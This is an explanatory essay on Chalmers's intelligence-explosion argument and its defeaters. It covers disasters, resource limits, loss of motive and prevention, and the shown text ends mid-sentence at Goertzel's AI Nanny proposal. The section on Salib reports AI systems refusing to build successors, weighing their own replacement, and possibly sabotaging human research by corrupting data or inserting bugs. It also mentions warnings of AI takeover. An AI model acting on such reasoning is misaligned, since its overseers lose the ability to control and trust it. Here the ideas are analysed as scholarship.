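# Chalmers's defeaters: what could stop an intelligence explosion

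## What is a defeater, and does the argument still say anything once defeaters are allowed?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual task would also be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. If each new machine did the same, the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

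In *The Singularity* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's idea as an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He uses both "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He concludes that superintelligent machines will exist within centuries, "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a loss of interest in building such machines, and deliberate efforts to prevent them. With so many exceptions, one may wonder whether the conclusion still commits him to anything.

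### The argument

Chalmers works with three levels. Human-level AI, which he calls simply "AI", is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries, absent defeaters.
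2. If human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries (give or take an extra one), absent defeaters.

Chalmers kept the time frames loose on purpose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought "centuries" was a cautious estimate that still left the conclusion interesting.

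Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that humans will before long be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would be human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. His argument for the second premise is that people can keep improving most methods of making human-level AI, including machine learning.

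The third premise is Good's reasoning, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first AI+ exceeds its maker by δ, it can design a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. The successor can do the same, and enough of these steps lead to AI++.

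The emulation argument has a premise about what humans will be *able* to do and a conclusion about what *will* exist. Being able to build something doesn't mean anyone will build it, so the argument needs a further principle, which Chalmers states in a footnote.

### Capacity, motive and circumstance

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters using the principle that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are missing or contrary motives. They include disinclination, where those who could build more intelligent machines do not want to, and active prevention, where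 someone stops the work by legal, financial or military means.

The definition covers machines as well as people. An AI+ that sees no point in making a successor is a defeater, and so is a parliament that bans the research. The condition applies to every step from AI+ to AI++. If that takes a hundred generations, a figure Chalmers mentions as an illustration, a capacity could go unused at any of a hundred steps.

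Many other things could stop an intelligence explosion without being defeaters. Chalmers sorts them with the formula "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". Self-amplification means that systems with more of some mental capacity, such as programming ability, can create systems with even more of it. Correlation means that this capacity goes together with others that people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Manifestation means that systems that have the capacity use it.

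Each term has a corresponding kind of obstacle. Structural obstacles are reasons why no self-amplifying capacity exists. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or each gain might lead to a smaller one, so that a 10 per cent improvement is followed by one of 5 per cent and then one of 2.5 per cent. With a correlation obstacle, machines would keep getting better at programming but no better at anything else of interest. Manifestation obstacles are cases where the capacity exists but nobody uses it, and only these are defeaters.

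A laboratory might have the people, method and equipment to build AI+ but never build it because a war destroys the laboratory, the researchers lose interest, or the government forbids the work. Each of these is a defeater, because it stops the laboratory from using a capacity it has. A second laboratory might have peace, money, enthusiasm and a free hand for three hundred years and still fail, because no method open to human beings produces a machine more intelligent than they are. This laboratory never had the capacity to build AI+, so its failure counts against the second premise itself. An outsider who knew only that neither laboratory had produced AI+ could not tell the two cases apart.

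The classification is unclear in two places. Chalmers points out one himself, which is that a shortage of resources might count as an unfavourable circumstance, or it might mean that the capacity was never present. He says that this "will not matter much for our purposes", and later lists resource limits among the situational defeaters without further comment.

Active prevention is the other borderline case. Calling it motivational makes sense if the builder is humanity as a whole, which could make AI+ but on balance chooses not to. It makes much less sense if the builders are researchers whose laboratory the police have closed, because they still want to build AI+ as much as before. By the footnote's test, circumstances are stopping them, so the same ban is a motivational defeater for humanity and a situational one for the researchers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the journal's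 2012 symposium of 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers describes motivational defeaters as "disinterest or deciding not to create successor systems". That wording fits a collective decision but doesn't obviously cover one party stopping another.

Chalmers knows of no knockdown argument against obstacles of any kind, but he considers manifestation obstacles the most serious. Among defeaters, he thinks motivational ones are the most likely. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees about disinclination. Chalmers's ranking groups a world that loses interest in AI+ with one that outlaws it, although the two would come about in very different ways. He also thinks it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters.

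### Is the conclusion trivial?

Chalmers presented the argument in a 2009 talk at the City University of New York, before the article appeared. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci attended and attacked it the next day on his blog, Rationally Speaking. Among other things, he complained that Chalmers had not defined his levels of AI and had given no positive reasons for his premises. He also objected to how Chalmers handled defeaters. Asked in the question period what a defeater was, Chalmers replied, by Pigliucci's account, that it was pretty much anything people or nature might put in the way of AI. Pigliucci wrote that without a classification and analysis of such things, the whole argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

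If a defeater were anything that could stop an intelligence explosion, Pigliucci would be right. Chalmers agrees that this definition would make the conclusion "near-trivial", so he stipulates a narrower one in the article. He may have tightened the notion after the talk, or he may have just answered a question from the floor loosely, but the published version has the classification that Pigliucci found missing. The example of the second laboratory shows that the classification makes a difference. Steeply diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion as surely as a war would, but they are not a defeater. If returns do diminish that steeply, the conclusion is false, even with the qualification "absent defeaters". Pigliucci's paraphrase also describes a defeater as a proof, but Chalmers means an event. A war could destroy a laboratory without proving that the laboratory could not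 have built AI+.

Richard Brown, a philosopher who had heard the same talk, defended Chalmers in The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again*. He mostly answers a different charge, that Chalmers had merely extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Brown says the argument instead starts from the fact that a blind process produced human intelligence, and adds that people could do at least as well and could then extend whatever method had worked. This gives reasons for the premises, which Pigliucci said were lacking, but doesn't address the charge of triviality. Brown comes closest to addressing it in the comments, where he takes Chalmers to mean that the singularity will come unless there is a catastrophe or "unless we actively try to stop it". The argument needs a short list like this to avoid triviality, but Brown's is a little too short because it omits the case in which people don't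 oppose AI+ but aren't motivated to build it.

So the conclusion has some content, but it is weaker than it sounds. Given the principle in the footnote, the claim that AI++ will exist absent defeaters amounts to little more than the claim that humans and their machines have, or will have within centuries, the capacity to produce it step by step. Many people deny even that, so it is worth arguing for. But someone who wants to know whether superintelligence will arrive must also estimate the chance that no defeater holds, and Chalmers gives no figure for that. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in the symposium that humanity might well destroy itself first, Chalmers answered that he was "happy enough with the limited conclusion".

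Part of Pigliucci's worry still applies to resource limits, a borderline case that Chalmers dismissed. Suppose that three centuries pass and every attempt to build the next generation of machines stalls because it needs more energy than anyone can supply. A defender of the argument could call this a situational defeater and keep all three premises. A critic could say that the capacity was never there and that the argument had failed. The definition of a defeater does not settle who is right, and until it does, no failure of this sort can count against the argument. A stricter rule would help, such as counting a shortage as a defeater only if the builders could have escaped it with better luck or different spending, but Chalmers does not give one.

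The economist Robin Hanson, another contributor to the symposium, had nearly the opposite complaint. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's survey of the commentaries, reports that Hanson accepts all three premises. As Chalmers summarises it, Hanson objects that the conclusion is too weak to be significant, because ordinary growth would lead to AI++ anyway. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the "Flynn effect"), and cultural and economic development also add to collective intelligence.

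Chalmers replies that Hanson has ignored the time frame. Gaining three IQ points a decade for 300 years would add 90 points, which would bring people to the level of AI+ but is far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Cultural and economic growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's reckoning it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain that large, and Chalmers finds no argument for expecting the next one within a few centuries.

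This seems decisive on IQ but a bit hasty on economic growth, because Hanson does have a precedent for sudden acceleration. As Hutter recounts it, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every fifteen years in the industrial era. But the next jump Hutter describes, to an economy that doubles every month or even every week, would follow from the rise of superhuman machines. If the trend needs those machines to continue, we still need a separate argument that they will exist.

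### How much the symposium said about defeaters

The 26 commentaries came from nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers and others including a physicist, a psychiatrist and an economist. By Chalmers's count, about four wholeheartedly endorse the claim that a singularity is likely, another eleven or so lean that way or discuss the possibility with sympathy, three are mildly sceptical, and about seven are thoroughly sceptical. These add up to 25 because he leaves out Brown's commentary, which is about consciousness. He thinks only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged his arguments in detail.

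About twelve of the articles deal mainly with whether there will be a singularity, or human-level AI at all. Very few commentators took up defeaters, although Chalmers had named them as the most serious obstacle. The only one Awret mentions as considering motivational defeaters is the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he imagines an AI+ with no wish to make successors. Hutter discusses defeaters in a sentence or two, then assumes there are none. Prinz raises catastrophe, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes a machine that would hold back the development of others. Judging by Awret's survey, no other commentator took up defeaters.

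Even the distinction between defeaters and other obstacles was not fully adopted. Awret gives Chalmers's definition correctly but then reports that two commentators, the computer scientist Drew McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck, consider "structural defeaters" more likely, a category that Chalmers's scheme does not contain. McDermott actually objects that no method of improving machines can be extended without limit. This objection is about capacity, and if it succeeds, it applies even in a world without wars or bans. Chalmers regretted that nobody in the symposium had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

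In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attacks the growth assumptions behind the argument. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as research goes on, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process of improvement, and that Chalmers supports proportionality with one observation, the difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author defend strong growth in *Rebooting the singularity*, partly with evidence from recent machine learning. Nearly all of this dispute is about structural obstacles. The exception is Thorstad's point that energy and capital may run short, because Chalmers lists such shortages among the situational defeaters.

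## Could a disaster or a shortage of resources stop it?

Chalmers devotes one paragraph to situational defeaters. He cannot exclude a global war, or a "gray goo" accident, in which tiny self-copying machines escape control and consume everything around them. He also cannot exclude a disaster on that scale caused by artificial systems themselves. He adds shortages of energy, money and other social resources. Any of these could occur before human-level AI, on the way to AI+, or on the way from AI+ to superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely they are.

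The timing of a disaster matters more than Chalmers acknowledges. Before human-level AI exists, only people can do the work of developing AI, so a disaster that wrecks their industry stops it. Once AI+ exists, machines can do the work too. A disaster could then kill everyone and still not be a defeater, provided the machines kept their power supply and went on designing successors. Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to value the destruction of the planet first and the creation of ever more intelligent systems second. Such a machine would continue the intelligence explosion until the disaster came. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months. A takeover would be a catastrophe for people, but it could also remove the only people who could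 stop the explosion.

### The simulators

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks a catastrophe is predictable, and he argues for this from the claim that superintelligence is likely. His commentary, *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), builds on the simulation argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom's argument purports to show that at least one of three things is true. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, or posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. As Chalmers summarises it in his reply to the symposium, Prinz's reasoning goes roughly like this:

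1. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and the resulting superintelligent beings run many simulations.
2. Simulated beings then greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, so we probably live in a simulation.
3. Our simulators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them.
4. So a catastrophe will probably stop us before we reach AI++.

The argument starts from the premise that superintelligence is likely and concludes that none will arise in our world. This isn't a contradiction, because the superintelligence in the premise is in the simulators' world.

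The second step needs more support than Bostrom provides. His argument is compatible with advanced civilisations rarely running such simulations, and Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at only about 20 per cent. Prinz could fairly argue for a higher figure, because he assumes that a singularity is likely, which makes early extinction less likely. He would still have to explain why superintelligent beings would want to simulate so many people like us.

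Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument and objects mainly to the third step. He expects that the great majority of simulations will run unobserved. Superintelligent beings might start millions at once, leave them running overnight, and collect statistics at the end. The danger to simulators is leakage, in which something inside the simulation gains influence outside it, and Chalmers thinks this danger is greatest when someone is observing. If the simulators also had good safeguards against leakage, an unobserved simulation would pose little danger to them, and they would not need to destroy it.

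This weakens Prinz's argument, but it rests on a guess about how superintelligent beings do science. In Slate Star Codex's *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander guessed instead that we should expect the simulators to have a monitor watching us, although he saw nothing to worry about. Chalmers also considers only one motive for shutting a simulation down. Someone who leaves a simulation running overnight may well end it in the morning, however harmless its inhabitants are. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene discusses whether the simulators might end our universe because of our own simulation technology, or because of experiments to find out whether we are in a simulation. A civilisation with AI++ could presumably run simulations on a huge scale, so this danger might arise at about the same point as the one Prinz describes.

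None of this makes a catastrophe predictable. We would have to live in a simulation, and the simulators would have to end it before AI++. If they switch it off when an experiment is over, we have no particular reason to expect that to happen before AI++ rather than after. Even if Prinz is right at every step, Chalmers's conclusion still stands, because a shutdown is a disaster and therefore a defeater. Prinz's argument counts only against the stronger claim that superintelligence will arrive.

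### Ordinary catastrophes

Prinz also argues that people may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before they reach a singularity. This is the better objection because it doesn't depend on simulators.

*Extinction of the Human Species* reviews research on much the same risks, including climate change, environmental degradation, nuclear weapons and engineered biology, as well as AI itself. Chalmers replies only "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and then settles for his limited conclusion.

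By Chalmers's account, the computer scientist Drew McDermott considers it a bad idea to think or talk much about the singularity when environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war, is more important. Chalmers answers that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He says that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves millions free to think about the environment.

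Chalmers is right about how to divide people's attention, but the two subjects are more connected than his answer suggests. Nuclear war is one of his own examples of a defeater, so anyone forecasting superintelligence also has to study the dangers McDermott raises.

### Delay and defeat

Chalmers writes in one passage that a nuclear war might "set back our technological capacity enormously", and in another that a global war might "stop technological progress entirely". A setback may only be a delay. If a war moved human-level AI from 2100 to 2150, it would still arrive "within centuries", and even an unqualified forecast with that time frame would come true. The later premises allow only decades, so a fifty-year delay between human-level AI and AI+ would matter more. To defeat the overall forecast, a disaster's effects would have to be permanent, or at least last for centuries.

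Common measures of catastrophe don't quite match what would stop an intelligence explosion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, but the survivors might resume AI research within a generation. Extinction is too strict a test before AI+ exists, because a small surviving population might never rebuild the industry that makes computer chips.

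The risk that a disaster will prevent superintelligence depends on how long superintelligence takes to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that permanently cripples technology. The chance of avoiding one for *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*, so the risk of disaster is about 1 per cent over ten years and 26 per cent over 300. A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon therefore has much less reason to worry about wars and plagues than one who expects it in three centuries.

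Forecasts made in 2026 disagree widely about how long the wait will be. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to what Chalmers calls AI+.

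Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors.

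The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. It considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave 2047.

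Different definitions don't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts before the panel expects it to beat a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier. The panel's later forecast may be partly due to its answering in April and May, before the METR report. The panel may also have been too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that managed 3.1 hours.

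The panel is more confident than Chalmers was in 2010 that human-level AI will arrive by 2100, but it doesn't expect it much sooner than he did. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, and the panel's figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance of it by 2039. The AI Futures Project's forecast differs much more from his. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the risk of a disaster is about 2.4 per cent by 2050 and about 0.1 per cent by the end of 2027.

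A shorter wait does less to reduce the risk of disasters caused by AI, because that risk may depend on how many new systems are built rather than how many years pass. If each of a hundred generations of machines carried a 0.1 per cent risk of a disaster that ended the process, the total risk would be about 9.5 per cent, whether the generations took a century or a year.

### Energy, money and places to build

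Chalmers admits that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because resources such as energy are limited. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems will probably find new ways to use energy. He says something similar applies to money and other social resources.

Whether "many generations" is enough depends on how quickly the need for energy grows. Suppose superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in some capacity and each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, so that it takes 49 generations. If each generation also needs 10 per cent more energy than the one before, the 49th needs a little over 100 times as much as the starting point, which may be manageable. If each needs twice as much, the 49th needs more than 500 trillion times as much, which is hopeless. Chalmers doesn't say what growth he has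 in mind. His point about new sources of energy also helps only once AI+ exists, so people have to find the electricity until then.

AI systems may need a lot of electricity. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to use 7 per cent of US electricity by 2030, about seven times the 2025 level. Another sevenfold increase would take about half of the present supply. Growth at that pace couldn't continue for long unless the supply grew or AI developers got more out of each unit of energy.

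Money is less dependable than energy because investors can withdraw it without any physical shortage. A fall in share prices would make it harder to raise money for new data centres, but it wouldn't remove the existing ones or the knowledge of how to build AI. A year of scarce capital could make a forecast of AI in 2027 wrong, but the scarcity would have to last for generations to do the same to a forecast that allows centuries.

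Data centres also need communities that will accept them. Someone could object to having one nearby without wanting to prevent superintelligence, so local opposition fits best under Chalmers's "social resources". A company that loses one site can spend time and money finding another, so this opposition would have to spread very widely to do more than delay the work.

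## Could people or machines lose the wish to build it?

Chalmers thinks it's possible that most humans will not want to create human-level AI or AI+ as the prospect gets closer. This disinclination would be an objection to creating the AI at all, not just to having a data centre nearby. He doesn't say why people might feel this way or how likely it is.

Hutter calls disinclination the "most (but not very) likely" defeater. He gives no reasons for this, and then says that resisting technology or market forces is politically very difficult, citing the slow discussions on climate change. He suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable, and compares society to a spaceship near a black hole that might escape in principle but lacks the engine power.

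A lasting loss of interest seems unlikely, since people are curious and human-level AI could bring its owners great wealth and power. Fear is a more plausible reason to stop, because researchers could stay fascinated by AI+ and still decide not to build it.

### How many builders must abstain?

Chalmers refers to reluctance among "most humans", but most humans will never build an AI. Their reluctance matters only if it affects the few who can. If any one of those few could succeed alone, all of them would have to abstain to prevent an intelligence explosion.

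Suppose 20 capable builders each abstain with probability 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 abstain is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, each builder would have to abstain with probability 99.7 per cent. Builders can also change their minds. If the 36 per cent covers one decade and builders decide again independently each decade, the chance that nobody builds for three decades is under 5 per cent, and Chalmers allows centuries in his forecast.

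This calculation is too pessimistic about restraint because real builders influence each other. Suppose a norm against building AI+ has a 90 per cent chance of holding. Each builder has a 99.9 per cent chance of abstaining if the norm holds, and a 51 per cent chance if it collapses. Each builder's overall chance of abstaining is still about 95 per cent, but the chance that all 20 abstain is now about 88 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from a collapse of the norm, after which someone will almost certainly build AI+.

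### A technology that nobody used

Norms of this kind exist. One concerns a form of geoengineering: spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that spraying could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year. The benefits could reach $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country could afford to do it alone, but as of March 2023 none had tried.

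Until 2006 a taboo discouraged scientists from publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. From 2010 on, researchers tried twice to run an outdoor experiment, but neither took place. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and they do not recommend experiments in their international reports, which seem to guide government funding. Environmental groups also lobby advisory committees and governments to stop any experiment that is proposed. Because nobody tests geoengineering, large countries seem unwilling to use it.

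AI Impacts also considers two better-known explanations, that geoengineering would give countries an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels and that no international body exists to govern it. The group finds neither sufficient, partly because large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is unclear.

The case involves both disinclination and active prevention. The countries were disinclined, but the researchers wanted to go ahead and other people stopped them. The countries' disinclination depended on that prevention, which is easy to miss if active prevention is counted as a form of disinclination. A government that seems uninterested in a technology may only be waiting for experiments that someone else has blocked.

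It is also unclear how tempted the countries were. Most of the benefits would go to the rest of the world, and the case study estimates a large country's own net gain at around $10 billion a year, a small sum for a government of that size. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from this case and two others, treats uncertainty about who would gain as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. It predicts that the makers of AI will keep more of the value they create, and mentions Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

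The other two cases are nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the start of restraint to 1964 for nuclear power and 1974 for the trials, so neither has yet lasted 65 years. The group lists many more plausible cases, including the genetic engineering of humans, but has not investigated them.

Nuclear power also shows that norms are local. Italy banned it while France built plants, and the ban still achieved what its supporters wanted in Italy. With AI+, a single country that built it would be enough to defeat the bans everywhere else. A single offender could also do far more than in other fields. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied a strong norm when he edited the genes of human embryos, and the result was a few children, whereas a builder who broke a norm against AI+ might start an intelligence explosion.

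The public can help create a norm, but its influence is hard to steer. AI Impacts notes that after the Chernobyl disaster, many people concluded that nuclear power should be abandoned, rather than asking for better reactors. A bad enough accident with AI could similarly turn people against the whole field. But the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the subject was young, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it. A norm against AI would require them to give up work they already do.

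### Would machines want successors?

As machines do more of the design of new machines, their motives begin to matter as well as people's. METR's report on Anthropic indicates that AI systems already help to build their successors. For now, people decide what to build. If a model refused to help, its developers could do the work more slowly themselves or train a more willing model. A machine's reluctance could stop an intelligence explosion only once people can't take the next step without the machine's help.

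Chalmers gives two reasons why AI+ might be reluctant to create further systems. The first is that people might design it that way. He describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first AI+ systems assign a strong negative value to creating successors. People study these systems and decide whether to continue. If they do, they give the next generation the same aversion. The plan is meant to slow the explosion, but the explosion would stop if people never gave permission.

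Chalmers calls the approach "very far from foolproof". Developers who train a system can influence its values but can't set them directly, and they may leave the aversion out to stay competitive. Even a well-designed aversion could be overridden in an emergency. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which saving the world requires building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. If some values are more rational than others, a view he associates with Kant, a sufficiently intelligent system might also reject an aversion that its makers gave it. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a system can be fully rational whatever its values, which would make a designed aversion more stable.

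His second reason is that AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that building successors is not in its interests. He doesn't develop the idea, but the law professor Peter Salib has worked it out in detail.

### Salib's argument

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the usual case for fearing AI. A system can combine great ability with any goal whatever. Almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. And alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. Salib points out that none of this depends on the maker being human. An AI that builds a more capable AI runs the same risk of losing control of it. (He uses words like "fear" and "want" for machines as metaphors. He needs only the assumption that capable systems act as if they had goals.)

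An AI that copies its own goal into its successor may still end up in conflict with it. Salib first considers an AI trained with rewards for the paper clips it makes itself. If it gives its successor the same kind of reward, the successor will want to make its own paper clips, and the two will compete for metal.

The AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared measure of success, so that neither can score without the other. Salib answers that a trained system may not care about the measure it was trained on. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value keys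 at least as much as chests.

In the same way, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its more capable successor discovers casting and comes to value that instead. The successor is better at making paper clips, but by the first AI's values it is a disaster. To pass on its values, the first AI would have to find them among billions of parameters, a problem human researchers have not solved either. The same problem arises if the AI retrains itself instead of building a separate machine, because the retrained version may want different things.

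Whether an AI will hold back from improving itself depends on which of three abilities it gets first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or aligning the result. Salib argues that recognising the danger is the easiest. A system that sets out to improve itself has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to recognise the danger. Improving itself also takes advanced machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than a capable and aligned one. He adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

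Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Machines might agree to hold back, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. If he is wrong and alignment turns out to be easier than self-improvement, machines will have no reason to pause.

### Is the argument convincing?

The more common view is that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. This view appears in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, but he denies that an AI could count on the improved system to use that ability for the same aim.

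That depends on the kind of improvement. Readers of a shorter version of the paper objected that an AI could improve a great deal through faster processors, extra copies of itself or narrow tools, none of which would have to change its goals. Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, but thought they were also less likely to transform what a system can do. He also argued that a large increase in speed could change a system's priorities. Chalmers's definitions partly support him, because they don't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. But a faster AI could use the time to work on alignment and end the pause sooner. Another reader suggested that it could do this work with temporary copies and delete them before their goals had time to drift.

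A more serious difficulty is that, by Salib's own account, developers are likely to stop running an obsolete model once they have a better one. An AI that declines to build a successor may then be replaced by one that people build, with goals it had no chance to influence. It might prefer to risk building its own successor. Salib suggests that machines could instead sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, but this is active prevention, which requires far more of the machines than reluctance does.

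Understanding the danger might not stop machines from building more capable AI, since by Salib's account people understand it and build anyway, partly because of an arms race. He claims machines would be better at holding back, but this depends on there being few of them and on their cooperating well, and developers can run many copies of a system and keep training new ones. If even one system in 20 is willing to do the work, the other 19 can't prevent it just by refusing to take part.

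Salib's argument also leaves out systems that help to build better AI without any goals of their own at stake. He says that people might improve AI using narrow tools that are unaware of their own situation. He considers this a serious danger but doesn't count it as *self*-improvement. Chalmers's argument needs only a series of increasingly intelligent systems, each creating the next. A system that cared only about completing the research its developers assigned could be part of such a series.

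So Salib shows how a machine could have a reason to stop, but not that most machines would have one. Even if they did, the reason would disappear once they learned to align their successors. He allows that the pause might be very long or indefinite, but a short one would only delay an intelligence explosion.

### One willing machine

A defender of the singularity could reply that a single AI+ is enough if it greatly values creating still greater AI+. Chalmers agrees that this may well be correct if such a system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it and block the path to superintelligence. He says the answer depends on the motives and abilities of future systems, which are difficult to predict.

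Developers will have a good deal of influence over whether the first AI+ is willing to help build more capable machines. A company that wants AI to speed up its own research has good reason to train a system that is keen to help, and to discard one that isn't. The first AI+ is therefore more likely to be willing than a machine picked at random from the possible ones. If the first one is reluctant anyway, it will also have to stop the others to prevent an intelligence explosion.

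## Could governments or others prevent it?

If even one capable builder is willing to do the work, someone else has to stop it. Chalmers considers it "entirely possible" that people will try, by legal, financial or military means, but "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". A ban that collapsed after 40 years would only delay an intelligence explosion.

In a footnote, Chalmers recounts a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent human-level AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Chalmers adds that one might even expect an arms race once governments grasp the possible consequences. By this reasoning, the US government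 would see its own AI+ as risky, but would see another country's, such as China's, as far riskier.

This argument gives a reason why a government able to stop its own researchers would choose not to. The reason holds only if the rival continues, so it is an argument against stopping unilaterally.

Hutter thinks preventing research on human-level AI would be hard but not impossible, and he expects preventing the development of faster computers to be even harder. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since governments kept building more powerful ones after seeing what the first could do. But Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts nuclear non-proliferation among the impressive things the world has coordinated on. The two observations are compatible because the countries that had the bomb improved it, while most others never built one. That record would count as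 a failure for AI+, because prevention fails if even one builder succeeds.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposes using a machine to prevent an intelligence explosion. The system would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which makes it AI+ but not superintelligence. It would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge number of robots.

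Its makers would program it to prevent any technology that threatened its work. It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Meanwhile it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and would stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals.

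Goertzel's case for trying to build it has five premises:

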